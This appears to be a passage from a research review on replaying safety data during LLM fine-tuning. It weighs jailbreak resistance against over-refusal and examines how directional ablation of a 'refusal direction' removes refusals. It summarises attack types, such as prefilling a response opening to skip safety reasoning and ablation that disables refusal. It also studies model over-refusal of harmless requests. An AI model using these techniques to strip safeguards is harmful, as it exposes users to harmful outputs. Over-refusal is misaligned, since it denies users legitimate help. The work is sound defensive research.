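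A stored response can explain the problem with a request before refusing it. This puts the decision after the first few tokens and trains the model to examine the request first. In *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on responses that summarized what the user wanted, judged whether it fell into a harmful category, and then refused. The harmless examples began with the same kind of analysis but ended with a helpful answer.

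The researchers also trained a version without the reasoning, so bare refusals can be compared fairly directly with reasoned ones. The training data for both versions included harmful requests rewritten in slang, in dialect and in persuasive contexts. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for some of the 26 attacks.

| Attack | Mistral, bare refusals | Mistral, with reasoning | Llama, bare refusals | Llama, with reasoning |
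|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 1% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Translation into Malayalam | 11% | 0% | 25% | 3% |
| Translation into Tamil | 1% | 0% | 23% | 2% |
| Instruction not to refuse | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Optimized text | 88% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Reasoning made no real difference against role play, where bare refusals already worked. That success isn't evidence of transfer, because the training prompts imitated role-play and persuasion examples from SORRY-Bench, which also supplied the test prompts. Reasoning helped most against attacks that the training data did not imitate. With bare refusals, optimized text succeeded against Mistral 88% of the time, close to the 89% an earlier paper reported for the original model. Reasoning cut this to 38%, a large improvement that still leaves a serious weakness.

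The reasoned responses may help partly because a stronger model wrote their analyses, which gave the trained model more to learn from than a stock sentence. Their fixed format may also help, since a model that always begins by summarizing the request is less likely to begin with the agreement an attacker wants. Yang and colleagues tested prompts that ask for a particular opening, but their listed attacks do not include writing the opening directly into the response, which would skip the analysis. That attack is worth testing on any model trained by replaying reasoned responses.

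When Yang and colleagues left out the harmless examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was 4% or less on every attack, but accuracy on both a math test and a general knowledge test was zero, evidently because the model had learned to refuse everything. With the harmless examples included, accuracy on both tests stayed within a few points of the original in most cases. The main results don't include a test on borderline harmless prompts, so it is unclear how much over-refusal the reasoned refusals cause. Writing out an analysis also makes every response slower, including those to harmless requests.

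*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) comes closer to replay. Its main method trains a model to reflect on safety during pre-training and again in later supervised training. Before fine-tuning each model on new data, the researchers mixed in about 30 examples from that model's own supervised training. After harmless fine-tuning, the reflecting model's attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4 was near zero. Its ASR stayed low even after fine-tuning on harmful data, which raised the ASR of two comparison models above 75%.

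Those comparison models had the same number of replayed examples, so replay alone can't explain the difference. The reflecting model also had an advantage at test time because the researchers ended the prompt with a marker that starts the reflection. The fine-tuning template did not include this marker, and changing the template between training and use can protect a model by itself, as it did in the math experiments by Lyu and colleagues. DirectHarm4 contains direct requests, so these results show that a model can keep its safety reasoning through fine-tuning, but not that the reasoning then stops jailbreaks.

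### Attackers who adapt to the replayed model

Most of these tests use a fixed attack set, in which every model receives the same prewritten prompts. An adaptive attack instead searches for a prompt that works on a particular model, using that model's responses or internal calculations. Replay changes which prompts succeed, so the jailbreaks in a fixed set may stop working even if an adaptive attack can find new ones as easily as before.

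Wang and colleagues tested the same models against both fixed and adaptive attacks. After the first round of training, attacks on the Defender succeeded at most 0.5% of the time in each of six fixed tests related to its training, including a code-based attack that had worked 68.5% of the time. An adaptive attack that was absent from the training still succeeded 96% of the time, which the second round lowered to 38%. Against the original model, this attack succeeded 100% of the time according to a rule-based check of the responses, but a language model judged that the original had resisted most of the attacks. Part of the later drop may therefore reflect a change in the wording of the responses.

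The other results from adaptive attacks are also mixed. The attack that left Mistral at 38% despite its safety reasoning optimizes text against the target model. This type of attack was also the hardest for the recovery examples to stop. Two other automated attacks tested by Yang and colleagues never succeeded against either model with reasoning.

All of these adaptive tests used models that were trained for safety without also learning a new task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replayed safety examples alongside new tasks but tested only with fixed prompts. Gupta and colleagues also used only fixed prompts, and their main test set comes from the same dataset as their training prompts. None of these studies tested multi-turn attacks. The Meta-Attacker was limited to single prompts, although one of its later strategies packed a series of innocent-looking questions into one message. A replay set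 of single requests contains no example of a conversation that gradually turns harmful, so there is little reason to assume that replay protects against this kind of attack.

To test whether replay restored resistance to an adaptive attacker, an experimenter can run the same attack on the usual three models with the same limit on attempts, and record the number of attempts needed for the first success as well as ASR. Suppose the attack eventually succeeds on every request for all three models, but typically needs 200 attempts on the starting model, 5 after plain fine-tuning and 190 after replay. ASR would be 100% for all three, even though replay had restored nearly all of the starting model's resistance.

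## Refusal of harmless requests after replay

Over-refusal occurs when a model generalizes refusal too far and rejects harmless requests. A model that learns to refuse from a few hundred examples has to extend those refusals to new harmful requests, but few of the examples show which requests it should still answer. Testing with borderline harmless prompts therefore helps show whether replay reactivated earlier refusal behavior, which should leave over-refusal at its starting rate, or taught the model a surface cue, which should raise it.

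### Two tests that give very different scores

XSTest contains 250 short, hand-written prompts that people checked for harmlessness. Many contain a word that sounds dangerous but is used harmlessly, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. OR-Bench is much larger, because its developers used a language model to generate the prompts and other models to check them. OR-Bench-Hard is a subset of over a thousand prompts that are difficult even for strong models. In a prompt of this style, a user might ask on behalf of a bank's fraud team how scammers win the trust of elderly customers. The subject itself is sensitive, so a model can't tell that the request is harmless just by recognizing the harmless use of one word.

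Refusal rates on XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard can differ widely. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B both refused 4.8% of the XSTest prompts before any fine-tuning. On a random sample of 500 OR-Bench-Hard prompts, Mistral refused 13.0% and Llama refused 72.4%, a difference that XSTest alone would not have shown.

Each test can also miss a change that the other detects. Llama's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard has little room to rise, so new over-refusal shows up more clearly on XSTest. OR-Bench-Hard's "harmless" labels are also less certain, because a machine-written prompt on a sensitive subject may have a harmful reading that the checking models missed. The starting model's refusal rate is therefore a better reference point than zero.

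### What each kind of replay does to harmless requests

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured over-refusal on the same models whose ASRs they reported. The table shows averages over three task orders, with ASR on HarmBench for comparison.

| Model and training | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, starting model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral-7B, plain fine-tuning | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
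| Mistral-7B, supervised replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral-7B, distillation replay | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral-7B, both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, starting model | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, plain fine-tuning | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised replay | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, distillation replay | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

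Plain fine-tuning made both models refuse fewer harmless prompts as well as fewer harmful ones. Llama's over-refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 61 points. Part of what people call safety erosion was therefore an improvement, and distillation replay undid that improvement. Llama's refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests returned almost exactly to their starting levels. Reactivation predicts this, although similar rates don't prove that the model refused the same prompts as before.

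Supervised replay left Mistral's attack success rate (ASR) 51 points below the starting model's and its over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard 53 points above. Mistral had learned to refuse more of any kind of prompt that sounded harmful. After supervised replay, Llama refused five times as many XSTest prompts as the starting model, although its ASR suggests a successful restoration. Reactivation alone can't explain the added refusals, because the starting model didn't make them.

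The replay set probably contributed to this, because all its harmless examples are written in the elaborate style of jailbreaks. It includes no short, direct questions that merely sound harmful, and both over-refusal tests consist largely of such questions. An experimenter could check this by replacing the elaborate harmless prompts with short, direct ones from WildJailbreak, the source of the replay set, and keeping everything else the same.

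Adding distillation reduced the over-refusal caused by supervised replay. On XSTest, adding the supervised loss to plain fine-tuning raised Mistral's over-refusal by 25.2 points, but adding it to fine-tuning with distillation raised it by only 9.4 points. For Llama, the increases were 21.4 and 6.0 points. On OR-Bench-Hard, however, Mistral still refused 60.5% of the prompts when trained with both losses, so distillation removed only a small part of the added over-refusal there.

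The difference between supervised and distillation replay is much larger than the variation between training runs. Over three seeds in one task order, Mistral's over-refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard averaged 67.7% with supervised replay and 18.5% with distillation. Gemma-2-9B's rate, measured in one task order, rose from 79.0% to 91.6% with supervised replay and to 82.4% with distillation.

The absolute refusal rates may be too high, because WildGuard, the classifier used to count refusals, can label an apology followed by a helpful answer as a refusal. Reading a sample of the released responses would show how often this happened.

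### Why task scores miss the cost

This over-refusal did not show up in the scores on the new tasks. Llama's code-completion score averaged between 52.8 and 53.9 with every training method, including plain fine-tuning. Replay also seemed to help the models retain earlier tasks slightly better, with scores falling by at most 1.2 points from their peak, compared with up to 2.3 points without replay.

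A model can refuse two thirds of OR-Bench-Hard and still do well at code completion, news summaries and science questions, because these tasks rarely resemble harmful requests. The refusals affect users whose harmless questions touch on drugs, weapons, fraud or violence, such as a nurse asking about overdoses, and would not show up in a benchmark of programming problems.

### A second comparison of replay methods

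Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal in a harder setting. They first trained LLaMA2-7B to be safe, using 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. They then fine-tuned it on one of three tasks. The reported attack success rates match those from their runs with 10% harmful task data, so harmful examples as well as forgetting could weaken these models' safety training.

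Two of the methods, distillation replay and Lisa, reuse safety data during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues had compared Lisa with their single-example repair. A third method, learning without forgetting (LwF), stores no safety examples. It penalizes changes from the starting model in the last layer of internal activations, measured on the task data. The table shows ASR and the refusal rate averaged over XSTest and two OR-Bench sets.

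| Method | ASR, math | ASR, sentiment | ASR, code | Over-refusal, math | Over-refusal, sentiment | Over-refusal, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Distillation replay | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 14.4% | 8.9% | 16.1% |
| Lisa | 1.8% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 18.0% | 8.5% | 23.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Whether this contradicts the finding that distillation replay adds little over-refusal depends on the starting model's refusal rate, which Alssum and colleagues don't report. If the starting model refused about 14% of these prompts, distillation replay preserved its behavior after math training, while with LwF the model refused fewer harmless prompts but still refused harmful ones. If the starting model refused only 3%, distillation replay made it more cautious.

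LwF has the best numbers here, but its ASR jumped to 55.6% when the harmful share of the math data rose from 10% to 20%, while the ASR with distillation replay stayed at 3.5%. LwF takes its signal from the task data, so it has no separate set of safety examples to counteract harmful ones. It may suit a developer who is sure the task data are clean, though even with clean data its ASR after math training was 2.7%, compared with 0.5% for distillation replay.

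### How much safety data is too much

Training on more refusals usually raises over-refusal, often after the benefit to safety has leveled off. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiments and in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense test, the models trained on the most refusals refused more than half of the harmless prompts.

The amount of training matters as well as the number of examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* repeats Bianchi and colleagues' training method on newer base models, with 1,000 refusals among 20,000 ordinary examples. Refusals of harmful and borderline harmless prompts rose together as training continued. During the early and middle parts of training, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms. It still answered the request, so an ordinary test of its answers would not have detected the change.

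In *DataRx*, Zhang and colleagues varied the proportion of safety data while training three models on math problems, and measured over-refusal on XSTest. Models that became safer generally refused more harmless prompts too. With Aegis, a small amount of safety data sharply lowered the attack success rate, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With BeaverTails, whose stored responses are often poor, adding more data made the models less safe. Extra safety data can therefore increase both refusals of harmless requests and answers to harmful ones.

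Larger safety sets don't always have this effect. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained on growing subsets of Egida, over-refusal stayed fairly stable in three of their four models, perhaps partly because the harmless test prompts, unlike most of the training prompts, were not written as jailbreaks.

Small replay sets may be enough to preserve safety. When Alssum and colleagues cut the number of stored examples for math training from 250 to 50, the attack success rate with distillation replay rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%. They did not measure over-refusal at the smaller sizes, so it is unknown how much smaller sets would have reduced refusals of harmless requests.

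### Does over-refusal come from the refusal examples?

There are two accounts of the cause, and Yuxiao Lu is the first author of both papers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* traces over-refusal to similarity between prompts. Training on a prompt x with response y also changes the model's prediction for another prompt x′, and for a small training step the change is approximately

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

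Here η is the learning rate, and A accounts for converting logits into probabilities. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training example, so it represents how that example pushes the logits. K compares how the logits for the two prompts depend on the model's weights. If K is large, training the model to refuse x also pushes it toward refusing x′.

To simplify the problem, the researchers considered only the first token of the response. They estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 borderline harmless prompts and 25 ordinary ones. The similarity between the harmful and borderline prompts was high and changed little during safety training. The training therefore did little to help the model distinguish the two groups, and refusals spread from the harmful prompts to the borderline ones.

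In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) give the other account, concluding that safe responses in the training data are not to blame for over-refusal. (This is a different team from the Lu and colleagues who added safety text to pre-training.) They trained base models without showing them any refusals. Instead, they collected harmful answers to harmful prompts and penalized the model for predicting tokens close in meaning to those in the harmful answers. They found that methods with and without refusal examples follow much the same trade-off between safety and over-refusal.

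The 2024 result need not contradict the similarity account, which doesn't require training on written refusals. A penalty on harmful answers also changes how the model responds to harmful prompts, and that change can spread to borderline prompts in the same way. The result rules out only the simpler explanation that models over-refuse because they copy refusals.

Distillation replay helps test both accounts because it uses the same prompts and stored refusals as supervised replay but produces much less over-refusal. Similarity alone can't explain this difference, since both methods start from the same model and therefore the same K. The difference must start with G, which keeps moving the model toward the stored refusal in supervised replay but disappears in distillation replay once the model has returned to its old behavior. Similarity would then determine which other prompts are affected,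 while the training target would determine how strongly.

The distillation results for Mistral fit a single trade-off between ASR and over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard surprisingly well. The two rates add up to between 65 and 68 points for the starting model and all three forms of replay, so each point of ASR that replay removed came with about one more point of over-refusal. On this evidence, distillation moved Mistral a shorter distance along the same trade-off without improving it.

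Llama shows the same pattern with a method that uses no refusal examples. SafeLoRA computes the difference in weights between the safety-trained model and its base version, then adjusts fine-tuning updates that point in a different direction from that difference. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it to Llama after plain fine-tuning, ASR fell from 38.3% to 20.3% and over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. Linear interpolation between the results for plain fine-tuning and the starting model gives about 45% over-refusal at that ASR. SafeLoRA seems to have moved Llama partway back to its old behavior, including its over-refusal.

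The XSTest results don't fit this pattern. Llama's ASR was almost the same with supervised replay (1.2%) as with both losses (1.4%), but its over-refusal was 24.9% with supervised replay and 10.5% with both losses. This comparison may slightly overstate the combined method's advantage, because its ASR on OR-Bench's harmful prompts was 4.7%, compared with 2.5% for supervised replay. Even so, a 14-point difference in over-refusal is large for such a small difference in safety. LwF's results also differ considerably from those of the replay methods. The trade-off between safety and over-refusal is common, but a better training method can improve it.

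### Ways to reduce over-refusal

The most obvious remedy is to add harmless prompts that look harmful, paired with helpful answers, which public collections such as *FalseReject* (2025) supply. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a related change on Mistral with both losses. They kept the replay set at 500 examples but changed the ratio of harmful to harmless examples from 70:30 to 50:50.

| Task order and ratio | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
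|---|---|---|---|
| Code last, 70:30 | 8.3% | 17.6% | 58.8% |
| Code last, 50:50 | 13.8% | 16.0% | 48.0% |
| Science questions last, 70:30 | 6.7% | 17.6% | 64.6% |
| Science questions last, 50:50 | 7.9% | 16.8% | 50.0% |

Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 to 15 points, while ASR rose by 1 to 6 points. On XSTest, over-refusal fell by only two to four prompts. The new ratio also left 100 fewer refusals in the training data, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from the extra harmless examples or from the missing refusals. Adding harmless examples while keeping all 350 harmful ones would separate the two effects.

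*Discern Truth from Falsehood* compares several remedies on the same models. One adds XSTest's harmless prompts, with answers, to the safety training data. Two others, SCANS and Surgical, adjust the model's activations while it is in use. The paper's own method, contrastive refinement, is applied before safety training. It trains the model to represent harmful and borderline harmless prompts differently by pushing their activations apart at a middle layer while holding the later layers fixed.

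The table gives over-refusal on 1,319 OR-Bench prompts and ASR on five sets of harmful prompts, both calculated from the published success rates.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, over-refusal | Qwen2.5-7B, ASR | Llama-3-8B, over-refusal | Llama-3-8B, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and ordinary examples | 66% | 5% | 41% | 7% |
| Borderline examples added | 47% | 5% | 41% | 9% |
| SCANS | 50% | 6% | 14% | 12% |
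| Surgical | 29% | 7% | 47% | 9% |
| Contrastive refinement | 29% | 6% | 15% | 9% |

Borderline examples helped Qwen considerably without raising ASR, but they did not help Llama on OR-Bench. On XSTest, whose prompts were in the training data, Llama's over-refusal fell from 21% to 16%. Llama may have failed to improve on OR-Bench partly because 250 short prompts about a limited range of misunderstandings don't teach a model how to treat OR-Bench's machine-written prompts. Developers who add borderline examples should therefore test on prompts from a different source.

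Contrastive refinement used those same XSTest prompts and helped both models on OR-Bench. This is good evidence for the similarity account, because the method reduced the measured similarity and over-refusal fell too. The method also lowered Llama's accuracy on one science test from 56% to 51%, and a judge model rated its answers above the baseline's only 46% of the time. These experiments started with base models that had never learned to refuse, so they don't show whether the method would help during replay, when a model already has refusals to preserve.

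The responses to harmless prompts need as much care as the prompts. Lu and colleagues (2024) report that adding borderline harmless prompts answered by another model damaged their models' language abilities. A developer could use the starting model's own answers, after checking that they are helpful. This would also avoid teaching the model a new style along with the new behavior.

Distillation needs no extra data, and in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments it kept average over-refusal within about five points of the starting model's rate on both tests. It is a good choice for a model that already distinguishes harmful from harmless requests fairly well, but it preserved Mistral's tendency to help with harmful requests and Llama's refusal of nearly three quarters of OR-Bench-Hard. Fixing either fault requires a different target.

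Another approach is to replace some stored refusals with safe partial answers. In August 2025, OpenAI described training models to give such answers, which it calls safe completions. If someone asks how a poison works, for example, the model could explain the symptoms and treatment but not how to obtain or administer the poison. Replaying such answers might teach the model to provide what is safe instead of refusing the whole subject.

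Partial answers could weaken a small replay set, though. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, 100 safety examples worked better when all the responses were refusals than when some were safe but cooperative answers. Longer responses also carry a risk. When Zhang and colleagues picked the longest responses from Aegis, Llama's attack success rate was 53.7%, compared with 7.5% for a random sample and 20.2% with no safety data. Their explanation is that extra length doesn't strengthen the refusal signal, but some of the longer responses may also have been unsafe. One of the safety examples that their selection method ranked lowest paired a request for help slipping an insect into someone's food with a response that went along with it. A developer who uses partial answers should read them closely and count them separately, because a judge with only two labels has to mark each one as a refusal or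 an answer.

### Choosing a mixture when both errors have a cost

The right mixture depends on how often the model will receive each kind of request and how bad each error is. Suppose it receives N_h harmful requests and N_b borderline harmless ones over some period. If a harmful answer costs c_h and an unnecessary refusal costs c_b, the expected cost is

N_h · c_h · ASR + N_b · c_b · over-refusal rate

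If 20 of 10,000 requests are harmful and 400 are harmless but borderline, Mistral's rates on HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard imply that supervised replay would prevent about nine harmful answers that distillation replay would allow. It would also add about 193 unnecessary refusals. Supervised replay is the better choice only if preventing one harmful answer is worth at least 21 unnecessary refusals, which may well be true for a request about biological weapons but not for one about copying a film.

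Changing the replay ratio from 70:30 to 50:50 looks better with the same traffic. Depending on the task order, each additional harmful answer would come with roughly 40 to 240 fewer refusals of harmless requests. The range is wide because ASR rose by only 1.2 points in one order, which is three of the 240 test requests. A developer should repeat the training with several seeds before relying on a difference that small.

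Refusal rates on benchmarks are also a poor estimate of refusal rates in real use. OR-Bench-Hard is a set of deliberately difficult prompts, so an ordinary user will get far fewer refusals than its scores suggest. The best test set is a sample of harmless requests from the model's users, with extra examples from sensitive fields such as medicine and security. It should also cover the languages and prompt styles those users will use, since over-refusal can rise in another language or on harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks while staying low on ordinary English ones.

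With such a test set, a developer can start with a small replay set, perhaps 1% of the training data, and try a few larger amounts and different ratios. The developer can then plot ASR against over-refusal for each run, drop any mixture that does worse than another on both measures, and use the cost formula to help choose among the rest. ASR should be calculated separately for the most serious harms, because a mixture that answers hundreds more harmless requests could have the best average result even if it complies with the few most harmful ones. Finally, the developer should test the chosen mixture on prompts that were not used to choose it.

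## What replay changes inside the model

If replay reactivates an old ability, the model should refuse through the same internal process as the starting model, whereas a newly learned habit may use a different process. Several research groups have studied what happens to the original process in fine-tuned models, mostly by measuring the refusal direction.

### Finding and removing the refusal direction

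For each token, a language model passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds its own results. The list at a particular layer is the token's activation, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find the refusal direction, an experimenter runs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model and records the activation at one layer and one token position near the end of each prompt. The experimenter subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one and divides the result by its length. This gives the refusal direction, a vector r of length 1.

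Suppose activations had two dimensions, with a harmful average of (5, 5) and a harmless average of (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r is (0.6, 0.8).

After fine-tuning, the experimenter repeats the measurement and compares the new direction with the old one using cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1, this means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the products. If the old direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the new one is (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the direction hasn't changed, and 0 means the two are at right angles. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0, so even 0.7 is a strong resemblance.

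The cosine shows how far the direction has moved, but not whether the model uses it to refuse. Directional ablation tests this by removing the direction from the activations while the model runs:

x′ = x − r(r · x)

Here r · x measures how far the activation x extends along r. For the harmful average, r · x is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so x′ is (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). For the harmless average, r · x is 2, and x′ is also (0.8, −0.6). The two averages are always the same after ablation because they differed only along r. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests, its refusals depended on r. If it still refuses them, it must be using some other difference between harmful and harmless prompts, or refusing whether or not a prompt is harmful.

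This test of refusal comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues. According to Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's summary, ablating one direction nearly eliminated refusal of harmful prompts in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, and adding the direction made the models refuse.

Later studies cited in the same review found that refusal involves more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, describe a cone containing all combinations of several basic directions with non-negative weights. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, found that no single vector fully represents refusal. Removing one direction may therefore be enough to switch off refusal in an ordinary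 safety-trained model, even if refusal involves others.

### How replay changes the direction

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the refusal direction before training and after each of three tasks. They used activations from layer 16 of Mistral and layer 12 of Llama on 112 harmful prompts from OR-Bench-toxic and 112 harmless ones from XSTest. They then ablated each model's own direction and used WildGuard to count its refusals on 60 other harmful prompts. The table gives averages over three task orders, with ASR on HarmBench for comparison. The last column is the share of refusals that disappeared after ablation.

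| Model and training | Cosine to starting direction | ASR | Refusal rate before ablation | Refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, starting model | 1.000 | 52.1% | 72% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B, plain fine-tuning | 0.737 | 69.6% | 15% | −29% |
| Mistral-7B, supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 99% | 19% |
| Mistral-7B, distillation replay | 0.976 | 46.7% | 70% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 94% | 30% |
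| Llama-3-8B, starting model | 1.000 | 5.8% | 97% | 69% |
| Llama-3-8B, plain fine-tuning | 0.891 | 38.3% | 64% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised replay | 0.827 | 1.2% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B, distillation replay | 0.995 | 4.9% | 98% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B, both | 0.992 | 1.4% | 95% | 54% |

The cosine is a poor guide to how safe the model became. In Mistral, plain fine-tuning turned the refusal direction by about 43 degrees and left the model far less safe, while supervised replay turned it by about 44 degrees and left the model refusing nearly everything harmful. The two new directions could still point different ways, so the cosine between them would be worth reporting. Distillation alone and the combined method both kept the direction almost unchanged, but their ASRs were 46.7% and 7.1%. A model can therefore learn many new refusals without much change in its refusal direction.

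The distance between the harmful and harmless averages is no more reliable. In Llama, it fell by similar amounts with plain fine-tuning (from 2.77 to 2.43) and supervised replay (from 2.77 to 2.51), although the ASRs were 38.3% and 1.2%, respectively.

Ablation separated the methods much better, at least in Llama. After distillation replay, Llama refused about 59 of the 60 prompts, but only about 17 after its refusal direction was ablated. After supervised replay, it refused all 60 with the direction intact and about 56 without it. The gap is too large to be explained by the small number of prompts, and it was just as wide when averaged over three random seeds in one task order. It also appeared after the first task, when ablation removed only 3% of the refusals from the model with supervised replay.

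After supervised replay, Llama's refusals no longer depended on the direction that the experimenters had extracted. This is the best internal evidence so far that supervised replay can teach a new way of refusing. After distillation replay, refusals depended on that direction almost exactly as much as they had in the starting model, as the reactivation hypothesis predicts. The same was true of the refusals that survived plain fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning had weakened Llama's original refusal process without replacing it.

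The Mistral results are much less clear. Ablating this direction removed only 42% of the starting model's refusals, so the direction did not fully explain refusal even in that model. Ablation removed 19% of refusals after supervised replay and 32% after distillation, but this was roughly a dozen refusals in each case, because the two models refused different numbers of prompts to begin with. The −29% for plain fine-tuning means that refusals increased, but the model refused only about nine prompts before ablation, so two or three extra refusals are enough to produce that figure.

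In Gemma-2-9B, which was tested in only one task order, ablation removed 15% of refusals after supervised replay, 59% after distillation and 64% after the two combined. As in Llama, ablation removed more refusals after distillation than after supervised replay, but the ranking of all three methods differed.

### Why refusals might survive ablation

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested one layer per model, one direction at a time, with 60 prompts from one dataset, and they don't claim that supervised replay spread Llama's refusals over several directions. A different single direction, or one found by the same method at another layer, might account for the refusals that survived.

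Over-refusal could also hide part of the refusal signal, because subtracting the averages cancels anything that the harmful and harmless prompts have in common. To extend the earlier example, suppose replay adds a third coordinate to the activations, and high values of it make later layers trigger a refusal. Its value is 4 both for harmful prompts and for harmless ones that sound harmful. The difference between the averages becomes (3, 4, 0), so ablation doesn't change the third coordinate and the model continues to refuse. The harmless prompts in this experiment came from XSTest, and Llama refused a quarter of them after supervised replay.

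The published results are consistent with this explanation. In all three models, the more over-refusal a form of replay caused on XSTest, the smaller its ablation effect was. But there are only nine results, and the training methods also differ in other ways. Researchers could test the explanation by computing the harmless average from ordinary requests that every version of the model answers, such as requests for recipes. If ablating the resulting direction removed most of the refusals, supervised replay would seem to have taught Llama a general tendency to refuse sensitive-sounding prompts.

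A very strong tendency to refuse could also survive ablation, because the test counts only responses that switch from refusal to answer. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above 0, and ablation lowers that score by 5. A model with a score of 3 stops refusing, but a model with a score of 20 does not, even though the direction contributed equally to both. Supervised replay may well produce a score that high, since it keeps pushing the probability of the stored refusal toward 100%. Recording the probability of a refusal before and after ablation, as well as whether the model refused, would show whether it does.

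### Recognizing harm and refusing it

The usual method is also ambiguous because its two sets of prompts differ both in whether they are harmful and in whether the model refuses them. The extracted direction could represent either difference. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 models with seven or eight billion parameters.

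"LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately" compares activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token that the chat template adds before the model's response. It examines harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the activations for accepted harmful instructions mostly resembled those for other harmful instructions. At the end of the template, they resembled those for harmless instructions that the model had accepted. The refused harmless instructions showed the opposite pattern. The activations therefore reflected mainly harmfulness at the first position and mainly refusal at the second, although in Llama-2 a strong refusal signal appeared only in the later layers.

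The team then changed the activations to see what each direction did. They took harmless instructions, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room, and appended a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, to which the right reply is "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the reply to "Certainly", meaning that the model judged the instruction harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction still produced "No". Pushing along either direction can make a model refuse an ordinary request, but only the harmfulness direction reversed its judgment of whether the request was harmful.

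Removing the template's closing markers lowered Llama-3's refusal rate on harmful AdvBench requests from 96.0% to 58.9%. Part of the refusal signal therefore seems to form only when the model processes those markers. This may help explain why a model can fail to refuse in an unfamiliar template even when it recognizes the harm.

Zhao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its representation of harmfulness. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found something similar with a different method. They fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful requests with harmful answers, which raised ASR on a set of cybersecurity requests to between 97% and 98%. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the activations. In the later layers, its AUC stayed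 above 0.97. (The AUC is the chance that the probe gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one.)

A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it. Tian and colleagues trained a new probe for each model, so the original mechanism could have changed while harmful and harmless requests remained easy to tell apart. A probe may also detect differences in vocabulary between the two sets of requests.

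These results make reactivation plausible, and they fit Guo and colleagues' account of refusal as routing. But they don't show that replay restores the link between recognition and refusal, because a model that learned to refuse in response to a surface cue could represent harmfulness just as well. A probe for harmfulness is therefore nearly useless as a test of replay, since it would probably succeed on the starting, eroded and replayed models alike.

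The separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals may also affect how the model handles harm categories missing from the replay set. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did. If several kinds of harm lead to a shared refusal signal, replaying examples from one category could strengthen refusal in the others. Nobody seems to have tested this during replay.

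Jailbreaks could interfere with either signal. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-Tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) concluded that safety training makes small weight changes that act mainly on unsafe inputs and move their activations into a separate group from those of safe inputs. Jailbreak prompts worked because their activations stayed closer to the safe group, so the model processed them as if they were safe.

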